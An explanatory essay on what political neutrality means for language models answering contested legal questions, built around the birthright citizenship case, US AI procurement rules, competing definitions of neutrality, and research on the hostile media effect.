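# How language models should answer politically charged legal questions and be judged neutral

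## Contested legal questions and why neutrality is demanded of models

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People ask chatbots built on these models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, whether a president's order is lawful, whether the Supreme Court ruled correctly, and who counts as a citizen under the Constitution. Many legal questions are not political. For example, a Democrat and a Republican who ask how many senators a state has want the same answer. On contested legal questions, which may concern what the law is, what it requires or what it should be, the answers people want divide along party lines. Someone who gets an unwelcome answer to a contested question usually has no quick way to tell whether it reflects the law or a fault in the model.

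### Birthright citizenship

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, makes citizens of all persons born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". For well over a century, those words were commonly understood to cover almost every child born on American soil, with narrow exceptions such as the children of diplomats. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14160, which told federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of newborns whose father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and whose mother was in the country either unlawfully or lawfully but temporarily. States, nonprofits and expectant parents sued at once, and several federal courts blocked the order.

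The dispute reached the Supreme Court twice. In June 2025 the justices limited lower courts' power to block a policy nationwide but did not decide whether the order itself was lawful. On June 30, 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, they ruled against the order by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a legal summary written for Congress, five justices (Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson) held that the order violates the Constitution. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that it was unlawful, but only because it violated the Immigration and Nationality Act, a statute that uses the same words as the amendment and that Congress can rewrite. Justices Thomas, Gorsuch and Alito dissented. This was the law as of August 13, 2026, the date of the summary. Overriding the constitutional holding by amendment would take two-thirds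 of both houses of Congress and three-fourths of the states.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks a language model, "Can the president end birthright citizenship?" may want any of four different things.

Someone who asks whether a president can end birthright citizenship may want to know what settled law says. In that case, the answer is that a president cannot do so by executive order. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*, quotes the holding, under which children "born in the United States to parents unlawfully or temporarily present" are citizens at birth. Anyone can check this kind of answer against the Court's opinion, but the right answer can change over time. In May 2026, a careful answer would have been that long practice and an old precedent, *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, favoured the children,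 and that the Court had yet to rule on the order. A model whose training text ends before the ruling will keep giving the May answer unless it looks the matter up.

Or they may want to know how lawyers argue a point that the courts have not settled. Until the ruling, that point was the meaning of "jurisdiction". The challengers read it as the government's ordinary power over people within its territory, including tourists and unlawful immigrants. The majority agreed, relying on the English common-law rule that birth within the king's dominions made a person a subject. It also relied on the aim of the Congress that drafted the amendment, which was to undo *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to formerly enslaved people and their descendants. The administration read "jurisdiction" as something closer to allegiance. Thomas tied it to the parents' domicile, their permanent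 legal home, which a temporary visitor does not have in the United States. Alito would have required that the child owe allegiance to no other country at birth. Both sides claimed that *Wong Kim Ark* supported them. Gorsuch joined Thomas but doubted whether the order could survive for parents who live in the country permanently in violation of immigration law, since everyone is domiciled somewhere. Even the dissenters, then, did not share a single argument for the order, so an answer that sets out "the conservative argument" simplifies their views. The law has been settled since June 30, and these arguments are now about whether the Court was right.

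A third person wants a forecast. After the June 2025 ruling on injunctions, the conservative outlet The Daily Wire reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi was "very confident" of winning on the merits, but the administration lost a year later. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the 2025 case said that birthright citizenship "is the law of the land", as Good Morning America reported. Someone could have fully agreed with her about the existing law and still expected the Court to rule the other way. There is still something to forecast after *Barbara*. Trump responded that Congress could end birthright citizenship without any "long and unwieldy Constitutional Amendment", as quoted in *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'* from the left-leaning site Common Dreams. Such a statute would fail under the majority's holding, but four of the nine justices did not accept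 that holding. Replacing one justice could therefore matter, and a sensible forecast would include a probability.

Finally, the person may want to know what the law ought to be. Trump called birthright citizenship "expensive and unfair". Jackson, in her concurrence, treated the rejection of any racial caste system as central to the amendment. No court opinion can settle a disagreement like that, although judges do stray into it. In arguing about what the amendment means, Alito also objected to a consequence of the majority's reading, which he said keeps a strong incentive to enter or stay in the country illegally.

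Problems arise when a model answers one of these questions and the reader takes it as an answer to another. "No, he can't" correctly reports the law, but a reader who thinks the policy is wise can easily take it to mean that he also shouldn't.

### Actual and perceived slant

Actual slant is an answer's departure from a stated standard, regardless of who reads it. The standard might be accuracy about the law or equal treatment of the sides, but someone has to state it before actual slant can be measured. Perceived slant is the side a reader thinks an answer favours, and how strongly. Readers can miss actual slant or perceive slant where there is none.

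A model might answer in July 2026 that the Supreme Court has ruled, that the children are citizens, and that no executive order can change this. Judged by its accuracy about the law, that answer has no slant, but a supporter of the order may still find it partisan because it leaves out the four justices who rejected the constitutional holding. Another model might answer the same week that experts remain divided, that each side has serious arguments, and that the courts have yet to decide. Readers in both parties who have not followed the case might well call that answer fair because it gives some credit to each side. But it is false, and it favours the side that lost by presenting a rejected position as still open.

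Whether an answer counts as biased depends on the standard. If the standard is equal space for each side, the verdicts are reversed, because the accurate answer fails it and the false one meets it. The claim that an answer is "biased" therefore can't be tested against evidence until the standard is named.

Slant can also be so small that few readers would notice it. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* (2026) distinguishes the five justices who ruled on constitutional grounds from Kavanaugh, who ruled against the order on a narrower ground. A model that merges the two may report that the Court held 6–3 that the Constitution protects the children covered by the order, which overstates support for the constitutional ruling, or that it struck down the order 5–4, which understates support for that result.

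### Where a default answer comes from

A model's default answer is the one it gives when nobody has given it instructions about political stance. Developers first train the model on a vast collection of text, from which it learns what tends to follow what. If most of that text describes the Citizenship Clause one way, the model will lean towards describing it that way too. Next, people or other models rate sample answers or write better ones, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Raters who like caution will tend to produce a model that reports disagreement even where a court has ended it, while those who like decisiveness will tend to produce one that presents open questions as settled. Finally, the company that runs the chatbot places standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation, and these may include directions for political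 topics. Any of these steps can introduce a lean unintentionally, and readers cannot tell from the answer alone which one did. A user can override much of the default by asking for, say, the strongest case for the order.

### Who asks for neutrality, and why

Few Americans so far get election information from chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults between October 12 and 18, 2026, just before the midterm elections, and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the news site FingerLakes1.com. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of the 8% who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. Checking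 claims is the use closest to asking whether an order is lawful, and about 6% of all adults used chatbots for it.

Surveys that ask broader questions report larger numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so as many as four in ten may do so at least occasionally. The University of Oxford reported from its Reuters Institute's 2026 survey that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across 48 countries and territories, although Press Gazette noted that it was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. None of these figures counts legal questions separately, so they give only a rough idea of the audience for chatbots' answers to them.

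One worry about that audience is nonpartisan. A popular model gives much the same default answer to everyone who asks, so a single error or political lean is repeated across many conversations. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In Verasight's poll, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

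The loudest demand, however, has come from American conservatives, who complain that developers build progressive views into their models. Researchers who test models' text have often found a lean to the left, though its size depends on the test. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, telling an audience that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with three complaints about models, none of which concerns a legal question. It says that one model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while accepting the same request for other races, and a third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear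 apocalypse.

The order governs only what the federal government buys. Agencies may procure only models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The second principle is therefore largely a rule against hidden judgments,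 and a model with a declared viewpoint might pass.

*Barbara* shows how the two principles could conflict. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory and systemic racism as DEI. Jackson's concurrence rests on what she called the amendment's "race-conscious remedial purposes". A truthful summary of the case has to report her argument, and a suspicious reader could see that as incorporating a concept the order forbids. The order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "neutral" or "partisan", so it doesn't settle whether that reader is right.

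Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the instructions for agencies on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write the principles into their purchasing rules and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. From every vendor they must request at least:

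- an acceptable use policy;
- summary documents about the model, system or data;
- guides for users;
- a channel for complaints.

For riskier uses, they may also ask how training affected factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling information that is "subject to individual interpretation", and how the vendor tested for bias. Vought's example of such a test is a pair of prompts on a political topic that are identical except that they ask for opposite sides, but he set no passing score. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

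Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare* in March, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. The June 2026 version required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The privacy group EPIC and its allies argued that an undefined standard of neutrality would let an administration press developers to suit its own politics. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the draft, and that the principles were one source of complaint.

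The GSA largely gave way on the wording. Its final clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. But the government may still run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. It therefore keeps much of the discretion that worried EPIC. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, by contrast, sent acquisition leaders templates for writing both principles into solicitations and contracts, and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. A developer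 that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore have to promise the Pentagon ideological neutrality and the GSA only reasonable efforts at factual accuracy.

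## Four views of what makes an answer neutral

The White House asked for neutral models without defining the word, and the people who have tried to define it disagree. Some want an answer to treat the opposing sides alike, and others want both sides to accept it as fair. A third group wants it to get the law right whoever objects, and a fourth thinks true neutrality is impossible and looks for workable substitutes. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks its chatbot Claude to give opposing viewpoints equal depth and to stay accurate, and hopes that people across the political spectrum will see it as fair. One answer can meet all three aims on most questions, but they can conflict on birthright citizenship.

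### Equal treatment

The case for equal treatment is that it leaves the judgment to the person asking. If someone is making up their mind about *Trump v. Barbara* and a model argues a little better for one side, or declines to argue for the other, it makes part of that judgment for them. Anthropic describes this as a failure to "respect the user's independence", and adds that people talking about politics don't want to be patronised or pushed towards an opinion.

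Anthropic wants Claude to keep political opinions to itself unless someone asks, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On request, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, and do it well enough to pass the ideological Turing test, which requires that people who hold a view recognise the description of it as one they would support. One trait that Anthropic has used in training sets a stricter standard, that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. These aims apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

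OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 because models now need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that a model under the revised Spec can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. One of the five values, human agency, is close to Anthropic's reason for even-handedness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains it as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

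The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new version of the Model Spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which emphasizes character and virtue. The two companies ask for much the same conduct on ordinary political questions, but the contrast may matter when the rules don't clearly cover a question.

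If the Spec has changed as little as Mowshowitz thinks, the definition of bias that OpenAI published a year earlier is probably still a fair guide to what approaching a question "objectively" means. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond factual disagreement;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
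- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side selectively;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The politics of a question should not change the substance of the answer. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five test questions that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, one asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" and another asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same.

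All this describes a default answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses political debate as an example of why a model needs defaults. A neutral stance can get in the way of helping someone explore an idea freely, so OpenAI sets a starting point that users and developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), users can change ChatGPT's tone and wording, but the controls "don't change the facts".

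Equal treatment gives a short answer to the question about settled law on birthright citizenship. A president can't end it by executive order, and the model should report this in the same way to someone who asks why activist judges rewarded lawbreakers as to someone who asks why Trump tried to strip babies of their citizenship. It would write "unlawfully present", as the Court did, instead of "illegal aliens" or "undocumented neighbours". Paired prompts are a stricter test. If one user asks for an essay arguing that the Court was right and another asks for one arguing that it was wrong, both should get a real essay. The essay against the ruling would build on Justice Thomas's argument about domicile or Justice Alito's about allegiance, with as much history and as few grudging qualifications as the essay defending it. A model fails this test if it writes five paragraphs for the majority and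 a list of things "critics claim" for the dissenters.

Critics object that equal handling makes weak positions look stronger than they are. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the spec, calls the approach "well-intentioned but crude". It argues that institutions that don't want to look biased often drift into vague both-sidesism, and that a model would do better to learn the difference between facts and values.

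OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for several perspectives only where there is no consensus, so neither rule requires a model to pretend that the order might still be in force. This works for settled law, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Equal treatment tells a model how to handle the views it includes, but gives little help in choosing them. When Trump signed the order in January 2025, a model that went by more than a century of common understanding could reasonably have treated the administration's reading as a fringe theory. Seventeen months later, three Supreme Court justices dissented from the ruling against it.

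### Equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model should answer a question on a controversial topic in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side.

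Stray arrives at his view by ruling out simpler ones. One is that a model shouldn't persuade anyone of anything. He takes the worry behind this seriously, citing an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved people's stated voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. But a model trained to have no effect on opinions would work to stop people changing their minds, if necessary by hiding or lying about good evidence. Requiring only truth is too weak, because a writer can mislead with true facts by leaving some out or framing the rest. An instruction to be "objective" doesn't specify which facts matter most.

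Stray concludes that the problem is one of fairness between people competing for power, and draws on three philosophers who wrote about it. John Stuart Mill held that a critic should take on the strongest version of an argument. John Rawls wanted citizens to justify their positions to each other with reasons that any citizen could reasonably accept. Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion in which everyone takes part as an equal and gives way only to "the unforced force of the better argument". On this account, it is fine for an answer to change someone's mind as long as the person saw the best arguments on each side.

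Wikipedia already uses a version of this standard. Under its neutrality policy, editors should aim for text that all the major participants in a dispute would agree presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. The policy calls this an empirical rather than a philosophical issue, and Stray takes that literally, since one can ask the participants whether they agree.

Stray writes that professional mediators practise "multi-partiality", which means favouring everyone equally. A mediator he quotes warns that favouring one party leaves the other without "the anchor of fairness holding the process together". A chatbot that both parties consult also needs the trust of both, because once one camp decides that it favours the other, it can no longer help them argue from a shared account of the dispute. Stray bases his argument on "the equal dignity of the people who hold"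 the opposing positions, without claiming that the positions are equally good. He also draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's point that a democracy has to treat factions with incompatible goals as adversaries, since shutting them out invites a struggle for power.

Stray would ask people whether an answer fairly represents their view, among others, rather than whether they agree with it or would have written it themselves. A supporter of Trump's order could therefore approve of an answer that reports the order's defeat.

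For birthright citizenship, a developer would first have to decide who the sides are. Stray counts each group with a major position in the debate as a side, though he thinks surveys might in practice be able to cover only three to five. Supporters and opponents of the order are two sides, and people who share Justice Kavanaugh's view, that the order broke a statute which Congress could rewrite, might make a third. An answer aimed at all of them would be much longer than "No, he can't". It would report the ruling and explain the majority's reliance on the common-law rule and on the repudiation of *Dred Scott*. It would also set out the arguments from domicile and allegiance in words that Thomas and Alito would accept, and mention what Congress might try next.

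The equal-approval standard also defines slant by how readers perceive an answer, so an answer that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as they can, has no slant. Under the other standards, someone can measure an answer's actual slant from its text and compare it with the slant readers perceive.

One objection is that people can approve of something false. In his own example, Stray put the question "Is the current war in Gaza a genocide?" to a small model from Meta and kept three of its answers, one leaning towards no, one leaning towards yes, and a balanced one with arguments both ways. He thinks the balanced answer is probably the right default, but notes that only a survey could confirm this. Yet that answer, the one likely to win the most approval, gets a basic point of law wrong. It concludes that genocide is "not a standard or universally accepted term in international law",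 although the Genocide Convention of 1948 defines the term.

Stray's reply to the general worry is that if the people on each side care about accuracy, an answer that leaves out important evidence or reasons badly will annoy the side it hurts, and that side will withhold its approval. This is plausible for errors that hurt someone who notices them. It gives less protection against errors that neither side can spot, which are common in law. For example, few people in a survey would notice if a model merged Kavanaugh's statutory ground with the majority's constitutional one.

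### Accuracy

One view puts accuracy first. Suppose a student on a temporary visa is expecting a child in Ohio and asks whether the child will be an American citizen. People who hold this view think a model should do what a lawyer should do, which is to state the law correctly and give every client the same answer, regardless of who dislikes it. A lawyer who told her only that people feel strongly on both sides would be failing her. The truth-seeking principle in Trump's order on AI procurement is an official version of this view, at least for factual questions.

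People who hold this view object that balance can mislead readers. A reader who doesn't know a subject has to judge the standing of two positions partly by how an answer handles them, and two paragraphs for each suggest that informed people divide about evenly. If they don't, the reader leaves with a false belief, even though every sentence was true. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead users about how legitimate a viewpoint is. They add that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that draws equally on both may have to include misinformation to stay balanced. Equal space also always helps the side with the weaker case.

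This argument is stronger in law than in many other subjects because courts rank authority formally. A Supreme Court majority binds lower courts and officials, while a dissent binds nobody, however good it is. A historian can compare Thomas's account of domicile with the majority's account of the common law and decide that they are about equally persuasive, but a passport clerk has to follow the majority. Giving each side equal space is therefore defensible when someone asks which side has the better history, but wrong when a parent asks whether their child is a citizen.

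The model would then answer the student with a plain yes and cite the holding in *Barbara* as its authority. It might give the dissents a sentence, or mention them only if she asked.

Accuracy is harder to judge when no court has settled the question, because there is no settled answer to check the model's answer against. In *Barbara*, nine justices had the same texts and precedents and could not agree on how to read the amendment. If the justices disagree on an open point, a model that presents one reading as correct is taking a side.

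Defenders of accuracy can answer that the model should report how far the legal authorities support each side and leave out its own verdict. Whether a question is open and whether it leans one way are both facts about the law. On this approach, presenting the two sides as evenly matched would have been misleading even in May 2026, before the Court ruled, because long practice and *Wong Kim Ark* favoured the children. This answer seems right for legal questions, but it doesn't cover whether birthright citizenship is a good policy. That question has no correct answer to report, so defenders of accuracy have to borrow from one of the other views to handle it.

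Stray's point that true facts can mislead applies more generally. Suppose one model writes that the Court relied on an old English rule about people born in a king's dominions to reject the order, and that four of the nine justices declined to join its reading of the Constitution. Another writes that six justices, including two Trump appointees, found the order unlawful, and that Congress drafted the amendment to undo *Dred Scott*. Both answers are accurate, but most readers could easily tell which side each one favours.

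One can reply that an answer's overall impression must be accurate too, not only each sentence, and that the user's question determines what belongs in the answer. The student needs the holding and perhaps the vote, but not who appointed each judge. This removes much of the freedom to choose slanted facts, though less when the question is broad, as in "What should I know about the birthright ruling?", because almost anything is then relevant and someone has to choose what to include.

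### Approximation

Fisher and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, statisticians, communication researchers and political scientists, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can achieve it. What looks neutral from one cultural or ideological position can look biased from another. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, since moderates have politics too. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.

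Even if a developer achieved neutrality, it would be hard to confirm, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. There are also technical obstacles. The people who produce the training text and rate the sample answers have biases. A model's answers vary randomly, so it could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular user's conversation.

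Fisher and colleagues think developers should still pursue neutrality, which is meant to leave people free to decide and to respect the fact that reasonable people disagree. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so they look for techniques that achieve partial neutrality. They describe eight, of which four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the models on offer. In the formulas below, M is the system and x is the user's question.

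| Applies to | Technique | What it requires | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model gives no answer: M(x) = ∅ | Utility, user agency |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model gives a related reply whose distance from the answer the user wants, y\*, is more than a threshold k: dist(M(x), y\*) > k | Clarity, user agency |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model gives all m reasonable viewpoints: M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Safety, clarity |
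| Single answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer yᵢ with a description of its slant, b(i) | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The answer is about the same whichever accompanying data, K or L, the system has: M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system whose bias matches their own | Safety, fairness |
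| System | System transparency | The system comes with a description of its bias, B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Range of models | Neutrality through diversity | Answers differ enough across n models: Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | Safety, clarity |

The last column gives the researchers' own judgments. In it, "fairness" means treating all viewpoints impartially, and "user agency" means the user's control and freedom to get the information they choose.

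Refusal is the easiest view to understand, but it is also the hardest to defend on a question about citizenship. It is fair in the sense that neither side gets an answer, as long as the model refuses both equally. But Fisher and colleagues point out that it can keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and the student in Ohio is an example. OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias, and Anthropic tests for them.

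A model that practises avoidance might tell the student that the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. Even a harmless fact can seem to hint at an answer. Fisher and colleagues note that when a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools, reporting the current share may seem to endorse it. Likewise, telling her how long the country has granted birthright citizenship might sound like an argument for keeping it.

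Reasonable pluralism is close to what this section has called a balanced answer. The idea comes from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but a developer has to make it precise. For example, a developer who accepts the dissenters' argument about domicile as reasonable must still decide whether the broader claim that no child of foreigners is a citizen is also reasonable. Long answers can also overload readers, and false balance is again a problem.

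With output transparency, the model could argue that the Court got it wrong and attach a label saying that the argument takes a conservative view. The reader then knows the argument's viewpoint, but the label doesn't undo the argument's effect. The label may also be hard to produce. A model that examines its own output for bias may make the bias worse, and when Fisher and colleagues wrote their paper, no classifier existed specifically for political bias.

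Uniform neutrality, at the system level, would give the student the same answer whatever the chatbot knew about her. It falls short on only one of the five criteria, the fewest of any technique. Models don't always achieve it, however. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. The equivalent here would be describing *Barbara* differently in English and Spanish.

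Reflective neutrality instead gives supporters of the order a model that supports it. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. OpenAI's rule against telling people what they want to hear seems to exclude this, unless the user asks for it. System transparency only requires the developer to publish the system's lean. It resembles the disclosure route in Trump's procurement order.

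The remaining technique leaves each model as it is and relies on people having several to choose from, much as a free press relies on having several newspapers. Stray finds this insufficient because a market of partisan models steers citizens into bubbles that suit their views, and because no company can work out in advance the right stance on every dispute in every country, so each model still needs a good default. Another weakness is that the formula measures variance, which rises when models disagree for any reason, and none of the eight definitions mentions truth. If half the chatbots on the market told people that Trump's order was in force, the range of models would count as more diverse and therefore more neutral.

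A developer can also combine techniques. Fisher and colleagues suggest a fixed decision tree that sorts questions and assigns a technique to each kind. Such a tree is open to inspection but rigid. For birthright citizenship, it might assign a direct answer to "What did the Court hold?" and reasonable pluralism to "Was the Court right?" But people who type "Can Trump end birthright citizenship?" don't say which of these questions they mean.

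If there is no neutral point, it's unclear what these techniques approximate or how one answer can be more neutral than another, and a developer could pick the cheapest technique and claim progress. Refusing everyone and explaining everything both count as approximations, though they have almost nothing in common. Raz's remark about degrees partly answers this objection. People can often tell that one answer is more partial than another without having seen a perfect one. An essay for the majority and three bullet points for the dissent are less impartial than two essays, whatever full impartiality would require. This helps in comparing two balanced answers, but not in choosing between a balanced answer and a refusal, which give up different things. For that choice, Fisher and colleagues offer their five criteria but no rule for weighing them. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in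 AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, therefore calls for research on which of the techniques users value.

### Factual questions behind the disagreement

The four views depend partly on claims about how people and models behave, which researchers can test. But no experiment will show whether a reader's independence matters more than a correct statement of the law.

Equal approval works only if partisans, meaning people who identify with a party or hold a firm position on the issue, can recognise a fair account of their own side when it sits next to the other side's. Research on the hostile media effect gives reason to doubt that they can. Opposed partisans tend to see the same even-handed report as biased against their own side. Stray accepts that the effect is real and guesses that on Gaza even the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side, a result that would be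 hard to tell apart from failure.

How well accuracy works as a standard of neutrality depends largely on whether people will believe a correct answer from a source they distrust. If conservatives who think AI companies lean left discount anything ChatGPT reports about *Barbara*, a correct answer will mostly inform people who already trusted ChatGPT. Fact-checkers have faced the same problem for years.

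People might be more willing to judge an answer neutral on a legal question than on other political questions. Some people accept a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, and they might also accept a model's answer that reports the ruling faithfully. But people may instead judge legal reasoning by whether they like the result. If so, citing the court will persuade few of those who dislike the ruling.

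Equal treatment depends on being able to measure slant in a text without relying on how partisans feel about it. That is doubtful if neutrality is subjective, as Fisher and colleagues claim, because any human or model grader also has a viewpoint.

The last uncertainty is how much accuracy an answer would lose if it were written to win trust. An answer that called the constitutional question unresolved might please more people in both parties than one that reported the holding. Stray argues that if the people on each side value accuracy, the answer they approve of will probably be rigorous too. Aiming for equal approval would then produce nearly the same answer for the student in Ohio as aiming for accuracy. But if people on either side don't value accuracy, a developer who tunes a model for approval will sometimes be training it to misstate the law.

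## Do partisans see bias in fair answers?

The doubt about equal approval is based on research into the hostile media effect, a field that grew after an experiment on television coverage of a massacre. Most of that research is American and much of it predates ChatGPT, so its findings may not hold for a chatbot's account of *Trump v. Barbara*. But they are specific enough to yield testable predictions.

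### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television journalists spent much of the following week asking how far Israel was to blame. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students six network news segments from this coverage, 36 minutes in total. "Partisan" here means someone with a position on the issue. Of the students, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 called themselves generally pro-Arab, and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings. Before watching, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel an average of 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

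Everyone saw the same footage and then filled in a questionnaire. These were the average answers:

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
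| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each side thought the programmes favoured its opponents, and the two sides disagreed about what the programmes contained. Each also expected the programmes to turn undecided viewers against it. That expectation is hard to dismiss as a tactical complaint, because partisans would presumably rather believe that a fair-minded outsider will come round to their view.

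Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable tended to see more bias against their side, with correlations of about 0.3 among the pro-Israeli students and 0.4 among the pro-Arab ones. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a dispute can think of more things that a programme should have mentioned but didn't. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated in this sample, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

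Neutral viewers gave the coverage 3.8 on a scale where 5 is fair, and on every question their average was closer to the pro-Israeli students' than to the pro-Arab students'. Later accounts often make the result tidier than it was. Feldman's review chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, for example, says that neutral viewers found the coverage relatively balanced. Vallone and colleagues thought it unsafe to conclude that the pro-Israeli students were right, because Americans who call themselves neutral may lean towards Israel without realising it, and because the better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two camps. They had no independent measure of the footage's fairness and left that to others. At least one group must have misjudged the footage, but we can't tell which from ratings of perceived slant.

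The effect was also harder to produce than its reputation suggests. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said that the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these readers felt strongly about either man, and the election was over. The Beirut experiment, by contrast, concerned a bitter, current dispute, and the researchers had recruited some of the students from campus groups devoted to it.

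### Recall, categorisation and standards

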